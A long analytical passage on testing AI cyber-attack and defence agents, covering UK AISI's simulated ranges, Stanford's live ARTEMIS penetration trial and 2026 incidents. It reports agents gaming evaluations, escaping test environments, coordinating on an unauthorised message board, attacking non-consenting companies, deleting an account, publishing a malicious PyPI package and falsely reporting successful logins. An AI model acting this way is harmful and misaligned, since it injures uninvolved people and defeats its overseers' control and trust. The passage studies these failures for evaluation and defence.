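None of these trials put a learned defence agent in charge of a live network with real users, though the papers' wording can suggest otherwise. Standen and colleagues wrote that agents trained in CybORG could be tested on "real-world systems", but their own test used virtual machines set up for the purpose. Du and Kiekintveld write of training in "operational networks", but explain that they mean an emulated network. Both used real operating systems and break-in methods, but nobody depended on the machines.

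A team can prepare for a live trial by testing the exact commands that the agent would send. *COHORT* (2026) writes each defence as configuration commands for real network devices and runs them on an emulated network that uses the manufacturers' own software. It then repeats the attack and checks whether legitimate connections still work. A check like this could have caught the problem with the Swedish team's first isolation command, which also cut off the machine's alerts. But it covers only the connections that somebody has listed, and long-established companies often have some that nobody remembers.

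According to Prinos and Brush, Microsoft advises customers to run each new security rule for 30 days in a mode that records what it would have blocked without blocking it. A developer could run a defence agent the same way on a live network and count the healthy machines it would have isolated. This would measure false alarms, the main weakness on the Swedish range, among real users without disconnecting anyone.

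Like replayed traffic, such a record doesn't show how people would react. An employee whose computer loses its connection may restart it, borrow a colleague's or move the work to a personal laptop, and an intruder may switch to another route. To observe these reactions, testers would have to let the agent isolate a few live machines, with their users' consent and a quick way to reconnect the machines.

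## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses cyber ranges to measure how well AI agents can attack. The Swedish team wanted to know whether its defence agents were good enough to use, while AISI wants to know whether an attack agent is dangerous enough to worry about. AISI will therefore overestimate the danger if the range is too easy and may underestimate it if the range is too hard.

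In April 2026, one model became the first to take over AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By December, two newer models had broken into a much better defended simulated network in every run they completed.

### How AISI runs a test

Each agent is a language model connected to a program that runs the commands it writes and returns the output. The model reads the output and writes another command until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's ranges, ran real Windows systems on virtual machines, though AISI calls its ranges simulations.

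In July 2026 AISI described its ranges as networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities that experts arrange into a chain of attack steps. The chain begins once the attacker has access to the network, so the ranges leave out how a real intruder gets in, such as by tricking an employee into opening an attachment. The testers give the agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and it works without help.

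In April, AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. It found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, kept making progress up to that limit, and expected it to get further with a higher one. A failed attempt therefore shows only that the model did not succeed within 100 million tokens, and an attacker with more money could pay for a longer attempt.

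Testers can score an attempt by the number of steps the agent completes or by whether it finishes the whole chain. Counting steps gives credit for partial progress, which matters because an intruder who gets two-thirds of the way through a network may already have found something worth stealing. Requiring full completion is stricter, and a model that is good at separate tasks may rarely achieve it. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which require finding a hidden piece of data in a target system. It finished AISI's long chain less than half as often.

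Someone also has to check how the agent got its score, because an agent that cheats may reach the goal without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

An attack on the weakly defended network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from the first survey of the network to full takeover, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, which means the seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18.

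Ten attempts say little about how often the model would succeed in the long run. If X is the number of successes in ten independent attempts, the ends of a 95% interval are the success rates at which

P(X ≥ 3) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ 3) = 0.025.

The first equation gives a completion rate of about 7% and the second gives about 65%, so the April result is compatible with either rate.

In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to the news article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The earlier version finished 3 of 10, but the difference could easily be chance. If the 20 results, nine successes and 11 failures, were split randomly into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished 3 of 10 attempts, and ten attempts per model are too few to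 rank it confidently against either version of Mythos Preview.

Small differences in reliability at each step also become large differences in how often an agent completes all 32 steps. If an agent had the same chance s of getting through each step, and one failure ended the attempt, it would finish with probability s³². Finishing 30% of the time would then require s to be about 96.3%, and finishing 60% of the time would require about 98.4%. The formula is crude, because real steps differ in difficulty and agents can try again, but it explains how a model that is only slightly more reliable can finish twice as often.

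Cooling Tower, a second range, represents an industrial site, where computers control physical equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems. Any range built as a chain of steps has this problem, because an agent that fails early never attempts the later steps. Starting some attempts further along the chain would help to test the model's ability to attack industrial systems separately from its ability to attack office computers.

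The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts in May. No earlier model had completed it, so this is better evidence of improvement than the scores on The Last Ones. The success came within weeks of the April failure, so any reassurance drawn from that failure was short-lived.

### Zero Energy

The designers of The Last Ones planted a way in, so they knew the range could be solved and how. On a live company network, there is no guarantee that a way in exists. AISI therefore spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted route. It announced the first results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

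Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The network has three separate installations of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions: one for the main company, one for network administrators, and one for research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and endpoint protection is running.

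The agent started on a Linux machine connected to the network, with no network login. Beyond that, the testers told it only its goal, which was to recover the password hash of the research section's main administrator account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows networks an intruder can often log in with the hash alone.

GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model that AISI tested shortly before its release in November, reached the goal in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429 per run. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short its twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol,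 an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. It had also expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, so even the range's builders had misjudged its difficulty.

Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* relays another site's report that the NCSC's review had found no complete route to the goal. If that is true, the models found something that experienced reviewers had missed, although the reviewers examined a design and the models attacked the network AISI built, which differed from that design.

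### Which way each difference biases a forecast

A company might want to use the Zero Energy results to forecast how likely GPT-6.2 Astra would be to take over the company's network. The test differed from a live attack in many ways, some of which would raise the forecast and others lower it.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| No people or AI agents responding to the attack | Too high |
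| Some Windows protections switched off | Too high |
| A router error let agents reach internal servers from the start | Too high |
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off | Too high for attackers using the public version |
| Security patches from before September 2026 | Too high for a company that patches promptly, too low for one that is years behind |
| No neglected old systems | Too low |
| No real users | Probably too low |
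| No internet access for the agent | Too low |
| No human help, and a limited budget | Too low |
| A small network with no cloud services | Unclear |

The absence of responders is probably the most important condition in the first group. Endpoint protection could block some actions automatically, but nobody read its alerts, disconnected a machine or changed a password. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would give an alert security team a good deal of time to respond. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote in a companion post that the results gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Diario TI reports that he also warned that detecting such an attack helps only if defenders react in time. A company that checks its alerts only on weekday mornings might lose control of its network overnight.

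AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections that did not work well on its virtual machines. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps certain login secrets in a protected part of memory that even an intruder who controls the machine should not be able to read. It might have kept an agent from collecting other people's logins before the final step, but not necessarily from completing that step, because it does not protect the central database of password hashes on an Active Directory server.

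The router error was unintentional. It let agents disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that the models had started from "a position of assumed compromise", though they still had no logins. The error made the Zero Energy test easier than its designers intended, unlike the oversight on the Swedish range, which had made that test harder.

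Live networks also contain misconfigured routers, so the error does not make the range unrealistic. But with the error, the result shows only that the models could get from a privileged position inside the network to the administrator's hash. AISI still doesn't know how often they would have reached that position by themselves. It plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

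Switching off OpenAI's safeguards makes sense for learning what the model can do. But the resulting forecast will overestimate what an attacker could do with the public version, because the safeguards may block the attack. This bias may shrink, since Haigh expects comparable abilities during 2027 in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters.

Most companies have servers they have forgotten about and employees who reuse passwords, and either can make it easier for an intruder to get in. Zero Energy had neither, and Haigh noted that it may be more secure than many live networks. Real users could occasionally hinder an attack by reporting something odd, but their normal activity would also make an intruder harder to notice. AISI had also turned off internet access, so the models could not look up documentation or download tools. This was also a worthwhile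 safety measure, because agents in an AISI exercise in July 2026 had taken action against real people and organisations.

Some of the errors push the result up and others push it down, but they don't necessarily cancel out. Nobody has measured their sizes, and a single condition, such as an active security team, could outweigh all the rest. AISI could measure some of them by changing one condition at a time. Twelve more runs of GPT-6.2 Astra with the router corrected would cost about $2,000 in tokens at the median price, which is very little compared with five months of building work.

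### Two meanings of "hardened"

An earlier assessment of GPT-6 Astra seems to contradict the Zero Energy result. In September 2026 the security laboratory Irregular, which had worked with OpenAI on its tests, reported that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". By December the same model had broken into AISI's hardened network in all 11 completed runs.

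Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used a set of 226 challenges called FrontierCyber. Each challenge gives the model a security objective against current, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and also found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products, including a database system and a mobile phone.

Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy ones, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, and Sol solved between 14% and 17% in each of these groups. The Hard challenges were no harder than the Medium ones for either model, which suggests that people are not very good at predicting which challenges will be difficult for a model. Neither model solved any challenge in the top group, Elite. That group had only seven challenges, according to Socket's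 *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. If they were a fair sample of such targets, a model that failed all seven could still have a success rate of up to about 35%.

Irregular does not define "fully hardened", but one of its examples suggests a meaning. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code. For this challenge, Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a layer that limits the damage such code can do. With the sandbox on, as it is in ordinary use, the attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it. "Fully hardened" therefore probably means that every layer of a product's defences is working.

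AISI calls Zero Energy hardened in the sense that experts have set up the whole network carefully. An intruder may be able to cross such a network by combining permissions, settings and small weaknesses in several systems, without defeating every defence of any one product. With Credential Guard switched off, Zero Energy would arguably not count as fully hardened by Irregular's standard. Both findings can therefore be true of the same model.

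Other testers use "hardened" differently. Socket reports that in OpenAI's own expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra produced a working attack on a "hardened kernel" within 12 hours. That attack raised the privileges of someone who could already run programs on the machine, which is different from breaking into it over a network.

The ambiguity matters because OpenAI's *path to astra* uses attacks on "hardened" targets to define the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the level at which OpenAI placed the model. A company would learn much more from a list of the protections that were on and off during a test than from the word "hardened", because an administrator could compare the list with the company's own settings.

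### Ranges with active defenders

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 experiments in which an AI attacker faced an AI defender on two ranges, one modelled on a company and one on a military organisation. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, instructed to imitate one of five well-known hacking groups. The defender was either the same model or a smaller one that specialises in security. It had 30 minutes to change passwords and tighten settings before the attacker started. Both then worked at the same time for about five and a half hours, while the defender read alerts and could block addresses or lock accounts.

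The attackers compromised the company network in all ten experiments and took control of 2 to 12 machines in each. On the military network, all ten experiments ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Changing the hacking group or the defender's model did not change this pattern, so the outcome seems to have depended mainly on the network.

The ten results on the military network are weaker evidence for AI defenders than they appear. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours in total to take over a military range, compared with 4 hours for a company one, so an attacker with five and a half hours might have failed on the military network even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped, because the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating the same scans. They may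 be right, but all 20 experiments included a defender, so there is no undefended run to compare with. Several of the researchers also work for Alias Robotics, which makes the smaller defence model.

In eight of the ten company experiments, the attacker took over Velociraptor, the program the defender used to monitor and manage the machines, and sent its own commands through it. Control of such a program lets an attacker investigate and control every computer on the network. Adding defenders to Zero Energy would probably make the range harder overall, but their tools might also give the attacker a route that it doesn't currently have.

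A range with defenders would also test evading detection, a skill in which GPT-6 Astra has shown little progress. In a separate set of short evasion tasks run by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time on average and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although GPT-6 Astra did better in every other category. Nobody was monitoring Zero Energy, so the models had little reason to hide there.

### From one range to real companies

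Twelve successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were below about 78%. That figure is 0.05^(1/12), calculated the same way as the bound for CrowdStrike's four updates, and it applies to repeated attacks on one network with one router error. As evidence about well-defended companies in general, the 12 runs are a sample of one network, which AISI designed rather than picked at random. *Synthetic APTs* shows how badly such a sample can mislead, since its company range alone would suggest that the attacker always wins, and its military range alone that it never does.

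The range also covers only part of an attack. Let f be the chance that an agent gets inside a company's network, a the chance that it could then find a route to its goal, and r the chance that it finishes before anyone stops it. The chance of a successful attack is

f × a × r.

Zero Energy provides evidence about a for one network. Even if a were 100% everywhere, a determined attempt would have a 6% chance of taking over the network of a company with f at 20% and r at 30%, and a 72% chance if f were 80% and r were 90%. These values are invented, but AISI's results fit both cases equally well.

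AISI showed that, under the conditions of the test, two models could find their own way through a carefully secured Windows network and take over its most powerful account without human help. One success would have been enough to show this, and the repeated successes make luck an unlikely explanation. Failures are less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve Zero Energy within its budget, but it might have with a larger budget or better tools.

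Knowing that the ability exists is enough for some decisions. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks by themselves. He didn't need to know the size of that share to advise organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. An attacker can try many companies, so even a low success rate is a concern. If each attempt cost $168 and one in 100 succeeded, each break-in would cost the attacker $16,800 on average.

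An insurer setting a premium, or a government estimating how many hospitals are at risk, needs to know what share of live networks the agents could compromise. More runs on the simulated Zero Energy network can't provide that figure. To measure it, testers would have to try the agents on a varied sample of live networks, with the owners' permission and the usual staff at work.

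## AI agents tried on a live university network

Penetration testing is an authorised attack on a network to find its weaknesses before criminals do. Professionals often do it on live networks, so AI agents can be tried there too, with the owner's consent. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents search the same university network. Jones (2025), in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, identifies it as the computer science network at Stanford, where most of the researchers work. The peer-reviewed version (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports the same results.

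The network had about 8,000 hosts in 12 sections, seven open to the internet and five reachable only through a private connection. Most hosts ran Unix, but the network also included a few Windows machines and many small devices. The researchers planted no flaws and did not add or remove any machines.

### The competitors and the score

Each professional received $2,000, a student-level account and a virtual machine with the usual attack tools. The researchers asked for at least ten hours of work, spread over up to four days.

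The agents used the same kind of virtual machine. Four already existed for coding or security work: Codex, Claude Code, CyAgent and MAPTA. A fifth, Incalmo, follows a fixed plan of attack and got stuck while surveying the network. The researchers built the sixth, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model divides up the work and starts sub-agents with instructions written for each task. Its triager checks that each reported flaw is new and within the agreed scope, then tries to reproduce it. When the supervisor decides it has finished, ARTEMIS summarises its progress and begins a new session, so it can work for many hours.

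ARTEMIS competed in two versions. One used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. The other, the mixed version, alternated between five supervising models from three companies and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Each version ran for 16 hours, and the researchers scored only the first ten hours.

A competitor's score was the sum, over all valid reports, of

TC + W,

where W is the weight for severity, from 8 for a critical flaw down to 1 for a merely informative one. TC is the technical complexity. If D is the difficulty of finding the flaw and E the difficulty of exploiting it, each on a scale from 1 to 10, TC is D + E for a flaw that the competitor exploited and D − 0.2E for one that the competitor only confirmed. ARTEMIS found a critical flaw in the department's name servers with a D of 2 and an E of 8. Such a flaw is worth 18 points if exploited and 8.4 if only confirmed.

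### Second place and $18 an hour

The table compares the agents that reported anything with the best of the professionals.

| Rank of 15 | Competitor | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed version | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 version | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
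| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

The paper's abstract reports that ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals and that some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Both claims are correct, but the second-place result and the $18 cost belong to different versions. The mixed version came second and cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour, but it came seventh and only 55% of its reports were valid. Both hourly costs cover only the use of the models, not the person who watched each run or the staff who separated true reports from false ones.

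The mixed version's second place doesn't depend much on how the researchers weighted the scores. It also comes second on severity alone, and third on complexity or on the number of valid reports. But the formula deducts nothing for false reports. A 3-point penalty for each one would have dropped the mixed version to third, behind a professional whose eight reports were all valid. Of the professionals' 71 reports, 69 were valid.

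Each version of ARTEMIS competed only once, so nobody knows how much its score would vary from run to run. According to an appendix, the researchers compared ARTEMIS with the professional who came third and used the comparison to design a second version. If that version competed, it had the advantage of a design based partly on how a skilled person had attacked the same network. The winning professional also had an advantage, having studied the network from outside before receiving a virtual machine.

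### What a challenge set would have missed

The researchers also ran the GPT-5 version on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. It solved 48.6% of them and GPT-5 in CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, the GPT-5 version scored 53.2 and GPT-5 in CyAgent scored 19.4. CyAgent stopped in under two hours and, according to Jones, Codex stopped after 17 minutes. A capture-the-flag challenge normally ends when the solver finds the flag, so it hardly tests whether an agent can decide what to do next after eight hours of work.

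Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and found nothing. ARTEMIS used the same models without any refusals, and they placed second and seventh. A tester who had tried only Claude Code and MAPTA would have given those models a score of zero.

Jones, whose company Gray Swan AI sells security testing for AI systems, concludes that benchmarks badly understate what current agents can do. The comparison between ARTEMIS and CyAgent partly supports him, because it shows that a challenge set can miss a large difference between two agents. It doesn't show how much benchmarks understate agents' abilities, because a percentage on Cybench can't be compared directly with a rank among ten professionals. Jones also calls the network hardened, which seems generous, because some of its Dell servers still accepted the manufacturer's default password and every professional found at least one critical flaw.

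Capture-the-flag challenges also mostly hide false reports. The solver scores only by submitting the hidden data, or flag, so wrongly believing that an attack worked does no harm. A live network has no flag, and the agent has to judge for itself whether it succeeded. ARTEMIS tried default passwords on some login pages, received the standard web response "200 OK", and reported that it had logged in. The logins had failed, and the sites had sent it back to the login page, which loaded normally and produced the "OK". A person would have seen the login form again and known at once. The triager was supposed to catch such errors by reproducing each flaw, but repeating the same request would have produced the same misleading response.

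The network's owner bears the cost of such mistakes. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) points out that benchmark success rates do not measure whether an agent's claims are true, although a client who receives a false report may pay to repair something that was never broken.

ARTEMIS worked through text commands and had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found that anyone could control certain Windows machines through TinyPilot, a device that shows a computer's screen in a web browser. ARTEMIS looked up known weaknesses in TinyPilot, reported two minor configuration faults and moved on.

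Using text commands helped ARTEMIS with an old Dell management server whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not load its page. The professionals gave up on it, but both versions of ARTEMIS set their command-line tool to ignore the encryption warning and got in. A challenge designer could include either machine, but would first have to think of a device that only a browser can operate, or one that modern browsers won't open.

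With 8,000 hosts, a tester also has to choose where to look. When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS started a sub-agent to investigate and kept scanning. It ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and 2.82 on average. One professional noticed a directory server that gave out information without a password, made a note to return, and never did. ARTEMIS exploited the same kind of weakness immediately. Its speed could also be a drawback, because it tended to report the first fault it found on a machine and move on, as it did with TinyPilot.

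Unlike a challenge set, whose designers know how many flaws it contains, Stanford's network had an unknown number, so nobody can say what share any competitor found. The professionals together found 49 different flaws, most of them noticed by only one or two people, and the best individual found 13.

The researchers then tested whether ARTEMIS had missed flaws because it could not exploit them. They chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had not, and ran the GPT-5 version on each with five levels of hint, from a detailed description to just the name of the machine. It found every flaw at least once, which suggests its main difficulty was recognising where to look. However, there was only one run at each level, and the results were erratic. For example, it found the TinyPilot flaw with a medium hint but missed it with the most detailed one.

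### Consent, scope and people watching

The university had agreed to the trial, and its policy on reporting security flaws gave the testers legal protection as long as they avoided destructive actions. The researchers gave every competitor a list of permitted network addresses. The agents' instructions also forbade them to publish university data or disrupt normal use, and allowed rapid password guessing only within reason. The professionals could restart a machine if an attack required it, but had to ask before doing anything more likely to be harmful than useful.

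Written limits alone are weak protection. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* warns that if the scope exists only as text in an agent's instructions, the agent can follow a link to someone else's server, and the client may learn of it only from the final report. ARTEMIS also had a triager that rejected reports about machines outside the scope, but by then the agent would already have contacted those machines.

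The main safeguard was therefore the computer science students, trained by the university's IT staff, who watched each session as it happened. They could stop an agent in three independent ways: ending its program, shutting down its virtual machine or cutting its network connection. A member of the IT department also monitored the network for signs of trouble. Staff repaired all the flaws before the paper came out. Lin and colleagues report that no competitor left the agreed scope or did anything unsafe.

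### What the safeguards changed

The IT staff knew about the test. When security systems flagged a competitor's action that the staff would normally have blocked, they approved it by hand. This kept the trial running, but it means the scores are almost no evidence of whether ARTEMIS could get past defenders who were trying to stop it. An attacker who scans thousands of machines is easy to notice, and on an ordinary day the staff might have cut off the connection within the first hour.

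The university could have told only a few senior people about the test and let everyone else respond as usual. That would have tested the defence better, but staff who believed the attack was real might have disconnected machines that students and researchers needed.

Other conditions made the competitors look less capable than a real attacker. They had about ten hours, whereas most penetration tests last one or two weeks. They also could not trick employees into revealing passwords or lock people out of their accounts, so the test did not show what the agents would do without these restrictions. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) notes that live testing in general has this limit, since agents may guess passwords repeatedly in a capture-the-flag challenge but a working organisation has to restrict such methods to keep its services running.

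### One network and a few runs

The trial covered one unusual network, that of a university computer science department. It had few Windows machines, whereas AISI's Zero Energy range consists mainly of Windows systems, so success on one is weak evidence of success on the other. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few competitors for meaningful statistical tests. Newer models, such as the two that solved Zero Energy, have also overtaken those in ARTEMIS. The low scores are therefore an outdated guide to what agents can do, although a weakness such as trusting a "200 OK" may persist in newer models until somebody tests for it.

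Tests on a live network are also hard to repeat. Once the staff have repaired a flaw, the next agent cannot find it, so a later model's score would not be comparable with an earlier one's. The researchers suggest building replicas for longer, repeatable tests, but it would again be uncertain how closely a replica matches the original.

The trial is least informative about rare harm. Scanning a large network can overload services, and an attack on a database can alter or delete its contents. Neither happened, but ARTEMIS completed only two full runs. With no serious incidents in two runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such incidents is 78% per run (1 − 0.05^(1/2)). If the 20 shorter runs with hints count equally, the bound falls to about 13%. The true rate may be far lower, but at 13%, a university that ran the agent every week would average six or seven serious incidents a year.

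### A trial with defenders at work

In August 2026 Armadin (2026), an American company that sells automated attack testing, described a much larger trial, conducted with consent at an institution it did not name. Over three days, 26,000 agents carried out 17 million actions against the institution's public systems, internal network and web applications. The agents started with no logins, and no one had configured the defences to let them through. Armadin reports 238 findings and 38 complete attack paths.

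Another company, TENEX.ai, ran the defence. Its analysts and AI agents investigated 101,169 alerts and decided how to respond without an agreed script, so the trial included the active defenders that were missing at Stanford. But the announcement does not report how many attacks they stopped, or how quickly. It is a press release from two companies that sell these services, and it includes no independent check and no comparison with human testers.

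Seventeen million actions in three days is about 66 a second, too many for a student at a screen to follow. Armadin instead passed every action through control software, with another AI model supervising. Human watchers at Stanford may already have struggled to keep up when eight sub-agents were working at once, and at Armadin's scale they could only watch summaries and stop the whole operation.

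The *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026), from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, turns such safeguards into general rules. Its first requirement is that the testing software check the agreed rules of the test. OWASP says the standard has 173 requirements, which also cover emergency stops, ways to undo changes, and points at which a person must approve the next step. A client can use these rules to decide what to ask for, but still needs evidence that the controls work. A trial as large as Armadin's could provide some, but the company calls its attack safe without publishing a count of outages, locked accounts or actions outside the agreed scope.

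## Evaluations of 2026 that reached real systems

Stanford consented before AI agents attacked its network, and people watched every session. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that agents taking cyber evaluations had attacked organisations and people who had not consented. Several of these agents had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They reached the live internet anyway and treated much of what they found there as part of the exercise.

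In the earlier cases, developers wrongly expected software to behave on a live network as it had in a test. In the 2026 evaluations, the agent also either failed to tell a test from a live network or noticed the difference and did not act on it. Researchers have to infer what an agent believes from its written reasoning and its actions, which sometimes conflict.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

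Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, after escaping a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

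The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought in July that the agents wanted the solutions to the test they were taking. METR concluded in August that the agents had mainly wanted to understand how the scoring program worked. Either motive suggests that the agents knew they were in a test, but doesn't show whether they understood that Hugging Face was a real company outside it.

Anthropic later recreated a simplified version of the attack in simulation. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in scoring attacked it in 38% of runs. This fits METR's account of the motive, although Anthropic kept the necessary break-ins simple to measure willingness rather than skill.

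### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems.

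All three happened in capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, the laboratory that later assessed GPT-6 Astra. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The machines were in fact connected, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular had made the same mistake with some of OpenAI's models, which also broke into a real target, according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*.

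Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm. It made no progress against a fictional company and then found a real one with nearly the same name. In four runs it broke into the real company's systems, and in one of them it downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that its fictional target would install it. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages to check them. One of these systems leaked login details, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

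The third model was one Anthropic used internally for research. Partway through the run, the test environment shut down the model's target machine because 24 hours had passed. The model then looked for the flag elsewhere, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's first search missed some records. In September, the company reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but an error in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. The model tried to end the task seven more times during the run. It also took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic then searched about 481 million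 records, including many from training, and found no other case as serious.

Mythos 5 chose its PyPI plan early in its run to attack its assigned target. In the other three incidents, the model left its target after it failed to find the flag there or lost access to the machine. A working way to stop might have prevented some of the harm in those cases. Anthropic reran the internal model from the point where its target disappeared and gave it a command for abandoning an impossible task. The model used the command in every rerun, within four turns.

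### Three responses to signs of reality

The three models in the July report responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise, because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network.

Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the year on the systems was 2026. When the security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took the scanners for scripted actors.

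The internal model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

In July Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up. It also noted that its newest model had behaved best, but cautioned against drawing conclusions from three cases. By September its researchers had replayed the incidents by restarting a model from a chosen point in the record, sometimes after editing the evidence it saw, and counting how often it continued. The table shows some of the results. Anthropic measured "continuing" differently for each model, so only rows for the same model are comparable.

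| Model | Change to the record | Replays that continued |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Registration record of a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the site was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Plain statement that the machine was live and not a replica | 0% by the original route |
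| Internal model | None | 94.5% |
| Internal model | Real company's name replaced by an invented one | 100% |
| Internal model | Reasoning that began by stating that the company was real | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already identified the company as real, so it needed evidence that it had no permission, and more evidence that the company was real made no difference. Stronger signs that the target was real increased the share of replays in which Mythos 5 noted this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it attacked just as often. Only a plain statement that the target was real changed its behavior, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays. Live websites may display notices about access, but their operators have no reason to state that the sites aren't replicas.

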